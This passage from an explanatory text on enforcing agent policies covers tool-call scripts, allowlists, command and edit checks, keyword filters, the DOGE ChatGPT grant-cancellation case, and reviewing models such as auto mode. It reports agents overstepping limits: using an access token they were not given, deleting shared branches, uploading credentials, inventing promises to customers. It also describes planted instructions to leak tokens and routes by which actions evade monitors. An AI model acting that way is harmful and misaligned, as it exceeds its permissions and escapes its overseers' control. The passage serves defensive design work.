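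The example comes from *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns such manuals into formal rules about the order of tool calls. Anand and colleagues found that agents often repeated a blocked call after a plain rejection, so their system quotes the violated rule and names a permitted next call, such as the distance check with both cities filled in. It also prevents the agent from finishing while the requested booking is outstanding. An ordinary block can't do this, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rule about order.

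They scored agents on the chance that all five runs of a task would succeed and follow the manual. On four groups of tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 62% to 77%, from 49% to 63%, from 21% to 40% and from 34% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained between 3 and 14 points. The weakest agent, Llama 3.1, sometimes couldn't act on the advice. It did better when the system intervened earlier and stopped it from generating the words of forbidden calls.

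*MENTOR* relies on language models as well as fixed code. The manual allows business class only for an urgent reason, and a second language model reads the traveller's request and records whether there is one. It also converts free-text results from tools into labels such as "500 km or more". If that model mistakes impatience for urgency, the code will correctly apply the rule to a wrong fact. Claude Opus 5 wrote the formal rules, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't prove that the rules match the manual. Compliance dropped when a weaker model wrote the rules. A company whose tools return numbers and fixed codes could avoid using a model to label tool results, but would still need one to label the traveller's request.

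### Forced confirmation

A policy often tells the agent to ask before it does something irreversible. A script can ask instead:

```
answer = ask_user(call.name, call.arguments)
reject unless answer == "yes"
```

When a script asks for approval, the user sees the arguments that the tool will actually receive, whereas an agent might describe the action wrongly or forget to ask. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested coding agents that could get past an obstacle with a destructive administrator command. The agents asked a person first in 28 of 45 runs. In at least 13 of the other 17, they never tried the command, so failing to ask was seldom dangerous. A script would still have guaranteed the question whenever an agent did try.

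Asking the user to confirm an action allows anything the user agrees to. This protects a traveller whose agent is about to cancel the wrong flight, because the traveller will object, but it doesn't protect a shop when a customer is offered $84 for a $48 kettle and clicks "yes". In that case, the shop's staff have to confirm the offer.

### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist names what may pass, and a denylist names what may not:

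```
allowlist:  reject if action not in permitted
denylist:   reject if action in forbidden
```

Allowlists and denylists both have gaps because nobody can anticipate every action. An allowlist stops an action its author forgot, even if it is harmless, while a denylist lets it through, even if it is harmful. If an allowlist covers a share *k* of the sound actions, counted by how often they occur, its false alarm rate is 1 − *k*. If a denylist covers a share *k* of the faulty actions, its miss rate is 1 − *k*. For example, a list of permitted refund reasons that covers 95% of sound refunds will stop the other 5%, about 495 a day at the shop's volume.

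The remaining errors come from actions that are right in some cases and wrong in others. An allowlist that includes a delete command also permits it on the wrong folder, while a denylist that includes the command blocks it even when someone needs to clear out old files.

Gaps in an allowlist are also found sooner, because they cause false alarms, which draw more complaints than the misses caused by gaps in a denylist. An allowlist is therefore the safer choice when the sound actions are few enough to list, as they are for a refund agent with half a dozen tools. A coding agent has far too many legitimate commands to list, so its designer usually has to accept either a denylist for commands or an allowlist with many false alarms.

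### Commands and edits

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested several of these checks on 9,930 computer commands for 482 installed tools. Of the commands, 1,986 are valid, human-written examples from a public collection. Althoubi made the rest by introducing one of four errors into valid commands, with 1,986 commands for each error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option (such as `--colour` for a program that has no such option) or an invalid short option (such as `-q`).

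The script first uses the command shell to check that the text parses and the program exists. It then looks up each option in a list it has extracted from the program's help pages. If it finds no options for a program, it lets the command through. The whole procedure takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command once the lists are ready.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
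| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, syntax | 50.0% | 0% |
| As above, plus long options only | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| As above, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All options, but abstaining on ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The option check is an allowlist, so it is expected to reject valid options that are missing from its list. All 198 of its false alarms were of this kind, because the script had failed to extract those options from the help pages. They were spread over 95 tools, with no more than eight for any one tool. Better lists would prevent most of them.

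Options with one dash and several letters, such as `-xvf`, are ambiguous because they may be a single option or several written together. When the script abstained on these, the false alarm rate fell from 10.0% to 7.0%. The catch rate stayed the same, but only because none of the damaged commands contained an error of this type. In real use, abstaining would let some wrong options through.

The 50% catch rate with no false alarms also follows from the design of the test. Althoubi used the shell's parser and program lookup to confirm which commands were invalid, and the script then used the same two programs to find them. It was therefore certain to catch two of the four kinds of damage, or half. The valid commands had already passed a program lookup before they entered the set. The result shows that these two checks don't wrongly reject complete, ordinary commands, and they take very little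 computation. But the program lookup can wrongly reject user-defined shortcuts, and the syntax check can reject an unfinished fragment.

It is less clear how many real mistakes the script would catch. Althoubi tried only 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all were valid. In the test set, four fifths of the commands are invalid. If only one in a hundred were invalid, only about 12% of the commands blocked by the version with a 7.0% false alarm rate would be invalid. The evidence fits well with Althoubi's suggestion that the syntax and existence checks should block a command, while a suspicious option should only produce a warning.

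A second experiment tested edits to computer code. An agent can tell the editing software where to make a change by giving line numbers, naming a function, or quoting the lines to be replaced. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and worked out the correct result of each in advance. The files then changed slightly before each edit was applied, as they might if another program had edited them.

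When a file's contents had shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without producing an error. Edits addressed by function name changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contain two functions with the same name. Edits that quoted the old text exactly never changed the wrong place. If the software couldn't find the quoted text, or found it twice, it rejected the edit, and the agent could reread the file and retry.

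That safety has a price. After the files had changed, exact quotation succeeded in only 18% of cases, and matching that ignored differences in spacing succeeded in 57%. Approximate matching, which accepts text that is merely similar, succeeded in 98% and put the other 2% in the wrong place without warning. For edits that changed two places at once, the silent errors rose to 39%. Althoubi then wrote a stricter version, which accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next candidate:

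```
if exactly one exact match: apply
elif best >= 0.90 and best - second_best >= 0.20: apply
else: refuse
```

This version made one silent error in 8,320 trials and applied about half of the single edits to changed files. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how edits are checked afterward. A team that runs thorough tests after every edit can use approximate matching, since the tests should catch the 2%.

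The experiment also suggests that tools should require inputs a script can check. A script can compare a quotation with the file, but it can't tell a stale line number from a fresh one because the number contains nothing to compare. Similarly, if a refund tool requires both the order number and the product name, a script can check that they match, which will usually catch a mistyped order number.

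All these scripts test whether an action is well formed, not whether it is wise. A command to delete a folder called "reports" has correct syntax, names a program that exists and uses valid options, so it passes these checks whether the folder holds old drafts or the only copy of the company's accounts. An edit can be applied exactly where the agent intended and still introduce a bug. Althoubi states this limit and leaves such questions to tests, human reviewers or a second model.

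### A rule in the prompt or in code

Hong and colleagues compared agents given a policy only in their instructions with agents given the same instructions plus scripts that enforced the policy. They used the airline, in-car and medical agents whose policies they had sorted earlier. In the runs without enforcement, the same scripts silently recorded each violation without stopping it.

| Agent | Tasks | Runs with a violation, prompt only | Runs with a violation, scripts added | Task success, prompt only | Task success, scripts added |
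|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, GPT-5, manipulative users | 50 | 62% | 0% | not measured | not measured |

The zeros were guaranteed because Hong and colleagues counted only violations of rules that their scripts enforce, and the scripts reject every call that would count as one. The medical agent had scripts for 23 of its 57 requirements, so it could have broken many of the others in every run and still scored zero. The prompt-only column is more informative because it shows how often a capable model broke rules that were in its prompt.

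One measure, the in-car test's score for following the whole policy, could have fallen short of 100%. It relies partly on a model's judgment, and it rose from 83% to 97%.

Task success rose in every comparison, which is the other result the design didn't guarantee. Many developers expect checks to get in the agent's way. The gains were too large to attribute to chance for the in-car and medical agents, but not for the airline agent. After reading the records of the runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that a rejection with a reason leads the agent to try something permitted when it would otherwise have finished with a wrong result. Reddy and colleagues saw the same pattern. Neither group can tell how much of the gain comes from the block and how much from the explanation.

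When the medical agent had two general tools for sending web requests instead of eight specific ones, it committed violations much more often, in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of runs with manipulative users. The narrower tools prevented many violations before any script was involved.

These experiments used models that are no longer the strongest. In October 2026, Dhuri tested newer ones to see whether a written instruction could replace an enforced gate. The instruction was a rules file, a page of text that coding agents load when they start work on a project. This part of the study used three agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Dhuri turned off their permission prompts and put them in situations that tempted them to take forbidden actions. For example, a service would refuse the agent's request while an old route marked "do not use" would have accepted it,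 or a document would tell the agent to send its access token to an unknown address. The gate was a filter in front of the service that blocked requests on a denylist.

Agents sent 11 forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, and the gate blocked them all. When agents had no gate and a neutral file with no relevant rules, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused three of them.

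An error in the launch script left open the main question, whether the rules file alone would have kept agents out. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the file, in each case with and without the gate, but the script switched the gate on for every run at these boundaries. Agents tried to cross in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it. Even a correct launch would have settled little, because each condition had 15 runs per boundary and Dhuri had set a minimum of 20 for any verdict.

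All five attempts came from OpenCode. Claude Code and Codex CLI, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, made none in 60 runs. A gate therefore has fewer actions to block when the agent behaves better, though 60 runs are too few to rule out a failure that occurs once in a few hundred. Written rules may also have some effect. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token that it had found but had not been given for the task. In the five runs with the file, which forbade this, the token never reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt.

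The rules file unexpectedly hurt one agent's performance on ordinary programming tasks. One line required certain requests to carry a key that lets a server recognise repeats. Codex CLI applied it to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99% to 68%. The scores of three other agents given the same line changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri concedes that the line could have been better written. But each agent has to interpret a written rule for itself, whereas the gate applied the same interpretation to all of them.

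Dhuri's gate could be complete only because Dhuri had built the boundaries and knew every forbidden route. A company with a large, old computer system may not have a full list of forbidden routes.

### Actions that the script never examines

A script can only check actions that pass through the place where it runs. If the shop's agent can also run commands on a server, it could contact the payment system directly without triggering the refund script. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect in *guardscope*, including calls to remote tools, direct network connections, programs that keep running in the background and jobs that the agent schedules for later. They also worked out which routes a check can cover from each place where checks usually run.

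| Position of the check | Routes always checked, of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | The full content of each call |
| Gateway with all tool servers routed through it | 3 | The full content of each call |
| Inside the software that runs the agent | 5 | Arguments, and in some designs the tool's name and the session |
| In the core of the operating system | 13 | Files, network addresses and the history of programs, but not which tool was called |

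No position for a check offers both wide coverage and detailed information. A check in the operating system can detect that a program contacted the payment system, but it doesn't receive the refund amount. Most of the products Toyoda and colleagues classified are in positions with narrow coverage. Combining a gateway with a check inside the agent's software gives more detail about the same actions but covers no additional routes. Every check outside the operating system's core misses the same five routes, including scheduled jobs and background programs.

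They confirmed part of this by replaying 15 fixed actions, without a language model, and comparing each check's own log with an independent record from the operating system. A gateway and an internal check together examined all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect unexamined. The operating-system product they tested did much worse than its position allows. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because it monitored only some of the events available to it.

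The experiment covered four of the 15 routes, so most of the table rests on analysis. "Checked" means only that the action passed through the check, so a script with a wrong rule would still get a perfect score. For example, the baggage script that was wrong 40 times out of 42 examined every baggage update.

For a narrow workflow, closing the other routes is easier than monitoring them. The shop can set up its refund agent without the ability to run commands and keep the payment system's password in the service that runs the script. An agent that reaches the payment system another way then can't log in.

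## Using keyword lists on free text

A script can compare a refund with the price paid because each amount is stored in its own field. A customer's message has no such fields, so fixed code can do little more than search it for particular words or patterns of characters.

Suppose the shop wants a member of staff to see every message that reports a dangerous product before the agent handles the refund. A word list for this purpose would work roughly like this:

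```
text = normalise(message)
hits = listed terms that appear in text as whole words
flag if number of hits >= threshold
```

Normalising the text removes differences that shouldn't affect matching. The code usually changes capitals to lower case, turns line breaks and double spaces into single spaces, and replaces variants such as curly apostrophes with standard characters. Some filters also reduce words to a stem, so that "burned", "burning" and "burns" all count as "burn".

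The simplest method is to search for each keyword anywhere in the text, even inside other words, but then "native" matches "alternative", and "diversity" matches "biodiversity". Whole-word matching prevents this by requiring a word boundary on each side. A regular expression can also allow for small variations. For example, `\bcaught (on )?fire\b` matches both "caught fire" and "caught on fire".

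The threshold is the number of keyword matches needed to flag a message. Raising it from one to two removes many false alarms, but the list then misses a customer who writes only "The kettle gave me a shock."

Each of these steps can introduce errors. Lowercasing text makes the surname "Gay" identical to the adjective, and "Polish" identical to "polish". Without stemming, a list that contains "minorities" misses "minority".

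### Adding terms to a list

Even a carefully built list makes both kinds of error. It can flag a harmless message, such as one from a customer who is in shock at the delivery charge or wants a refund for a Fire tablet. It can also miss a report of danger that contains no obvious term such as "shock" or "fire", like "My son has blisters from the handle" or "it went bang and all the lights went out".

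The next table uses invented numbers to show what might happen as the shop extends its list. Of 1,000 messages, 40 report a danger. One keyword match is enough to flag a message.

| Terms on the list | Dangers caught | Miss rate | False alarms | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "electric shock", "caught fire" | 12 | 70% | 1 | 0.1% | 92% |
| As above, plus "burned", "smoke", "sparks" | 24 | 40% | 15 | 1.6% | 62% |
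| As above, plus "shock", "fire", "hot" | 32 | 20% | 110 | 11.5% | 23% |
| As above, plus "hurt", "smell", "melted" | 35 | 12.5% | 190 | 19.8% | 16% |

The first extension of the list catches twelve more dangers and adds fourteen false alarms, which is worthwhile. The last catches only three more and adds eighty. A real shop would see different figures but the same trend. If a single matching term is enough to flag a text, a new term can only add flags, so it can never increase misses or reduce false alarms. People also tend to think of the most distinctive terms first, so the terms they add later are more ambiguous.

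The shop could remove some false alarms by adding an exception for "Fire tablet". But if the exception covers the whole message and not just the phrase, the code will miss a customer's report that their Fire tablet caught fire.

### Strings with a fixed form

Patterns work much better when their target has a fixed form. In a payment card number, for example, the last digit is a check on the others. The check doubles every second digit, starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. For a valid number, the total is divisible by 10. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers use for testing, gives 30. If the last digit is mistyped as 2, the total is 31 and the check fails.

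A random string of sixteen digits has a one in ten chance of passing the card-number checksum. If 10,000 messages a day quoted a sixteen-digit parcel number, a pattern for "sixteen digits in a row" would flag all of them, and adding the checksum would leave about 1,000. Checking the opening digits can reduce this further, since card companies use only certain ranges. Most misses come from how people type card numbers. Normalising the text can remove spaces within a number, but it can't rejoin a number that a customer has split between two messages.

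Access keys, the strings that let one program log in to another, can be even easier to find with a pattern. The code-hosting company GitHub starts its personal access tokens with a set prefix and ends them with a 32-bit checksum, which a random string would pass about once in four billion tries. A password such as "kettle2019" has no fixed form, so no pattern can reliably separate it from ordinary text.

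A pattern of this kind can detect a string but can't be used to tell whether the string should be there. The test card number, for example, passes the checksum even though it belongs to nobody. Yang's fifty command patterns missed most dangerous actions for a related reason. They match notorious commands that have a fixed form, which dangerous actions in general lack.

### Names, topics and refusals

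Names cause some of the most obvious errors. In March 2025, the Associated Press obtained a list of more than 26,000 images that the US military had marked for removal in a purge of material on diversity. The list included photographs of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently only because the file contained the word "gay". It also included people with that surname. A case-sensitive search for "gay" would have spared the aircraft, but it would also have missed a headline that began with "Gay". An exception for "Enola Gay" would have been easy to write, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it.

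Phrases are also a poor guide to what a text does. Many researchers who test the safety of language models used to measure how often a model refused harmful requests by counting replies that contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method wrongly counts replies in which the model apologises and then helps anyway, and it misses refusals that use words not on the list.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti, Robey and colleagues, 2024) compared phrase matching with the majority judgment of three experts on 300 replies. Phrase matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed 90% of the time. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters agreed 91% of the time and became the benchmark's judge. Llama Guard, a smaller classifier built for safety, agreed only 72% of the time, so using a model did not guarantee accuracy.

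The experts in that comparison were answering the same question and largely agreed on the answers. Keyword lists and models both have a worse problem when nobody has decided what the question is.

### The humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and films. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and the court papers describe in unusual detail how officials used a word list and then a language model. The fullest account is the judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

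In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They were officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, and neither had experience awarding grants.

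Fox had already searched every grant description for terms he had listed on a spreadsheet tab called "Detection List", such as "gay", "tribal", "indigenous", "equality", "citizenship", "solidarity" and "melting pot". He sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these labels were subjective. One of the "craziest" grants would have used virtual reality to present Indigenous knowledge and culture at two ancient sites in the American Southwest.

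The list was biased in a way that more careful matching could not fix. As the plaintiffs point out in American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), it did not include "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual", so it picked out projects about some groups of people and not others. It would also have flagged the NEH's own founding law, which uses two of the listed words when it tells the agency to support work that reflects the "diversity" of American heritage, including "tribal" communities.

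The two sides disagree about how much the list mattered. Fox says he discarded the list and didn't use it to choose grants. The plaintiffs reply that he emailed it to himself on the day he finished sending the cancellation notices. McMahon counts keyword searches among the methods DOGE used to select grants.

Nobody disputes that Fox took the descriptions of 1,162 of the grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable and sent them to ChatGPT with the standard question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters, begin with yes or no, and give a reason. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how the model understood it. ChatGPT received only the short descriptions, not the applications or the reviewers' reports.

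The words "at all" had much the same effect as a threshold of one hit. Most projects in the humanities relate to some group's culture or history, so a model that takes the question literally can nearly always find a connection. ChatGPT said yes to each of these:

- A whaling museum planned a new pavilion for a whale skeleton. Its description promised an "inclusive" experience, and ChatGPT gave that as its reason.
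- The Boston Symphony Orchestra wanted to digitise recordings of old radio concerts. ChatGPT reasoned that this would share "valuable cultural heritage".
- A foundation wanted to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany. This, according to ChatGPT, celebrated the culture of the Dutch colonial period.
- A historian was studying how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. ChatGPT summarised the project and added "#DEI".

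In the whaling case, the model did what a word list with stemming would have done. The plastics case is more surprising. Nothing McMahon quotes from the description matches Fox's list, so the model seems to have produced a false alarm that the cruder word list would have avoided.

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but she cites no test of it, and the loosely worded question could explain many of the answers on its own.

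### From the answers to the cancellations

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the ratings from NEH staff. Reports of the case often mix up the resulting numbers, which count different things.

| Number of grants | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Grants whose descriptions Fox sent to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants on the combined "DEI" list, because of ChatGPT's answer or a staff rating |
| 1,477 | Grants on the final lists to cancel |
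| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that DOGE spared |

The 1,057 grants include some that staff had flagged and ChatGPT never saw, so dividing 1,057 by 1,162 to get 91% does not give the rate at which ChatGPT answered yes.

The final lists also show that an answer of "no" gave a grant little protection. DOGE cancelled about 420 of the roughly 460 grants that weren't on the DEI list, or about 91%. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox presumed these grants were wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. Most of the roughly 40 survivors were archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington. For many grants, then, the check affected the reason entered on the spreadsheet more than whether the grant survived.

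Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, reviewed some of ChatGPT's reasons but had no power to act on them. He received the spreadsheet without knowing that ChatGPT had written part of it. On 1 April, he recommended sparing every grant whose stated reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the notices under McDonald's name. When lawyers later showed him the reason given for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, he said it mischaracterised the grant. The government couldn't identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

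The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It argued that it had no duty to fund every kind of speech, and that it had not chosen grants by race, sex or any other protected characteristic. It said its aims were to reward merit, end preferential treatment and cut waste. It also argued that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used the tool only to help explain how a grant might relate to DEI.

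On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs. She found that the cancellations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She dismissed the argument about ChatGPT, calling it the government's "chosen instrument" (passage also quoted in Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. According to a summary by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026), she ordered the government to withdraw the notices and permanently barred it from enforcing the cancellations.

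McMahon wrote that many of ChatGPT's classifications were incoherent, but that the violation was singling out disfavoured ideas, which would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had identified DEI perfectly. The case therefore doesn't show whether word lists or language models are better at classifying grants.

The case shows why a workflow should keep a record of its checks. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government resisted wider disclosure until the court compelled it in December 2025. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the methods. Without a lawsuit, a researcher who lost a grant would have had only a form letter that mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

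### Scoring a check without a definition

ChatGPT's false alarm rate can't be calculated, because that would require a reference label for each grant, and the people involved didn't agree on what DEI meant.

The precision of the same "yes" answers depends on whose judgment is taken as correct. It was zero by the NEH staff's ratings. Fox drew the 1,162 descriptions from grants that staff had marked as not applicable, so every "yes" was a false alarm. If Fox's own view is taken as correct, the precision was close to 100%, since there is no known case in which he rejected a "yes".

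A grant for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which Black Americans were killed, shows where the difference comes from. ChatGPT said that the film related to DEI. Fox agreed because it was "focused on a singular race", while McDonald did not think it involved DEI. Both men understood the film but defined DEI differently. Fox judged a project by its subject, and McDonald looked for an attempt to promote a social or political view. McMahon used another definition, under which DEI is the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable.

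A stronger model might have given more consistent answers and fewer silly reasons, but it would still have had to guess which definition Fox wanted. Without knowing that definition, nobody could tell whether "citizenship" belonged on the word list either. DOGE could easily have discovered this problem before anyone wrote a list or a prompt, by asking two people to label the same fifty descriptions separately and comparing their answers.

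China's rules for generative AI services are more measurable, though much of what they restrict is political speech. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in early 2024. The 2024 document calls for a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms and classifiers that cover all 31 risks it names. It also requires the service to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

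The second limit matters most for word lists. The questions a service should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by blocking every message that mentions a sensitive subject. But providers compile the question sets themselves, and a provider that chooses easy questions will get rates that overstate how well its service works.

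## Setting up a model to review decisions

Unlike a keyword filter, a model can interpret a customer's message, but someone still has to tell it what to look for. DOGE gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and one vague question. A more careful designer has to choose which model to use, what to show it, what criteria to give it, whether it should reason before answering, and which answer it should favor in unclear cases.

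Anthropic has described in detail its design choices for auto mode, a feature it added to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026. By default, Claude Code asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests, and it worried that people who approve so many stop reading them closely. Users could turn the requests off, but that also removed the protection. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

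Anthropic was mainly worried about overeager agents. In one incident at the company, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

### Actions that skip the reviewer

Many actions never reach the reviewing model. Fixed code first allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text, and any command that the user has chosen to always allow. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those later. The model reviews the rest, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project folder.

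A user's own rules can defeat this arrangement. A user tired of approving requests may have allowed every command that starts with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it can write. Such broad rules are becoming more common. Auto mode suspends them but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run one named test. Even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author didn't foresee. For users worried about this, Anthropic provides a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands.

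The shop could apply the same principle by letting its agent look up orders freely and sending only proposed refunds to the reviewer.

### Choosing the reviewing model

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to check its own work, but according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), language models rate an action as safer when they attribute it to themselves. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's planted instructions. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated. A test that uses actions the model didn't generate can therefore make self-review look better than it will be in practice.

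*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared self-review with separate review on 50 simulated airline tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the customer-service agent. A task counted as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The agent passed 46% of the tasks without review, 50% when it had to reconsider each proposed change using the policy and a checklist, and 58% when a separate call to GPT-5.4 reviewed the changes using the same material. The two kinds of review differ by only four tasks, so this is at best weak evidence for separate review, but it is consistent with the work on self-attribution.

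Using the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini as the reviewer preserved half of the gain. The agent passed 52% of the tasks, and each trial cost about 13% less.

Some models are too weak to review decisions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and planted a fault in 300 of 400 recorded runs. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, given the same instructions, caught 86% of the faults and flagged no clean runs. Since Mohammadi tried only one small model with one set of instructions, size may not be the whole explanation.

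OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended. They chose GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. Anthropic's auto mode started with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and *Permission modes*, in its current documentation, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default.

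Asking one model several times and taking a majority vote seems to add little. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter reviewer took three times as long with three votes and showed no measurable gain, largely because all three votes tended to miss the same faults. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) explains the failure of its own juries the same way. When the jurors were copies of one Qwen3 model, the estimated correlation between votes was 0.94 to 0.97, so extra votes added almost no new information.

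### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in the material it receives. In four of Mohammadi's six kinds of fault, the agent's final reply to the customer stays exactly the same. For example, the agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check. When the 14-billion-parameter model received only the customer's request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. Those figures look like catch rates, but the model flagged the faultless versions of the same runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore uses a different measure:

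discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their faultless originals flagged.

The reviewer that saw only the reply had a discrimination of zero. The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs when it was given every step of the run and told to check each one. The instructions also mattered, since discrimination was 0.69 when Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only about the reply.

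A full record doesn't guarantee that the model checks everything in it. In another kind of fault, the agent did its work correctly and then added an invented promise to its reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that nobody had mentioned. The reviewer that checked each step caught all 8 cases with one wording, an apology with a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 cases with the other three wordings. Mohammadi didn't test a separate check of the reply, but a shop worried about false promises should probably add one.

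Some policies also require the reviewer to see the conversation. If an airline requires customers to confirm a booking, the tool call that makes the booking looks the same whether or not the customer confirmed. When Kang and colleagues removed the dialogue from their reviewer's input, the agent completed none of its 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, compared with 26% when the reviewer had the dialogue. Without the dialogue, the reviewer was slightly better at stopping forbidden changes, but only because it stopped permitted ones too.

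More material can also make a reviewer worse, which is why Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. The agent could use its explanations to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. The reviewer seldom needs the tool results. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation", the reviewer can block the action without seeing the file, because it can see from the user's messages that the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

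Anthropic tried other combinations. When it added the explanations and tool results, the reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and lets the agent's framing influence the verdict. When the reviewer saw only the actions, it missed the least but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The final choice still has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

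When one agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent requests looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the second agent starts.

OpenAI made the opposite choice about tool results. According to *Auto-review*, its documentation for the Codex reviewer, the reviewing model receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. This access would help with job abc123, but it exposes the reviewer to planted text. The companies' published error rates don't show which design is better, because each company used its own test cases.

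Neither design transfers directly to refunds, because a customer can't authorise the action herself, as the user of a coding agent can. Kang and colleagues tell their reviewer to trust only facts that a tool has confirmed, whatever the customer claims. The shop's reviewer should likewise treat the customer's message only as evidence about what happened to the kettle.

### Writing the criteria

Auto mode's instructions have a fixed part, which is the same for every user, and three parts that a company can edit. The fixed part explains how to work out what an action does. For example, if the agent writes a program and runs it, the reviewer has to judge the program and not just the command that starts it. It also explains how to recognise permission. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

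The first editable part lists what the company trusts. By default, auto mode trusts only the project the agent is working on and the online repositories already connected to it. It treats every other destination as external, including the company's own storage, until someone adds it to the list. Entries are written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic advises companies to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer.

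The other two parts contain block rules and exceptions. The original version had more than twenty block rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. Exceptions allow harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement. Anthropic has since divided the block rules into two kinds, and the current order of precedence is as follows.

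| Rule or request | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
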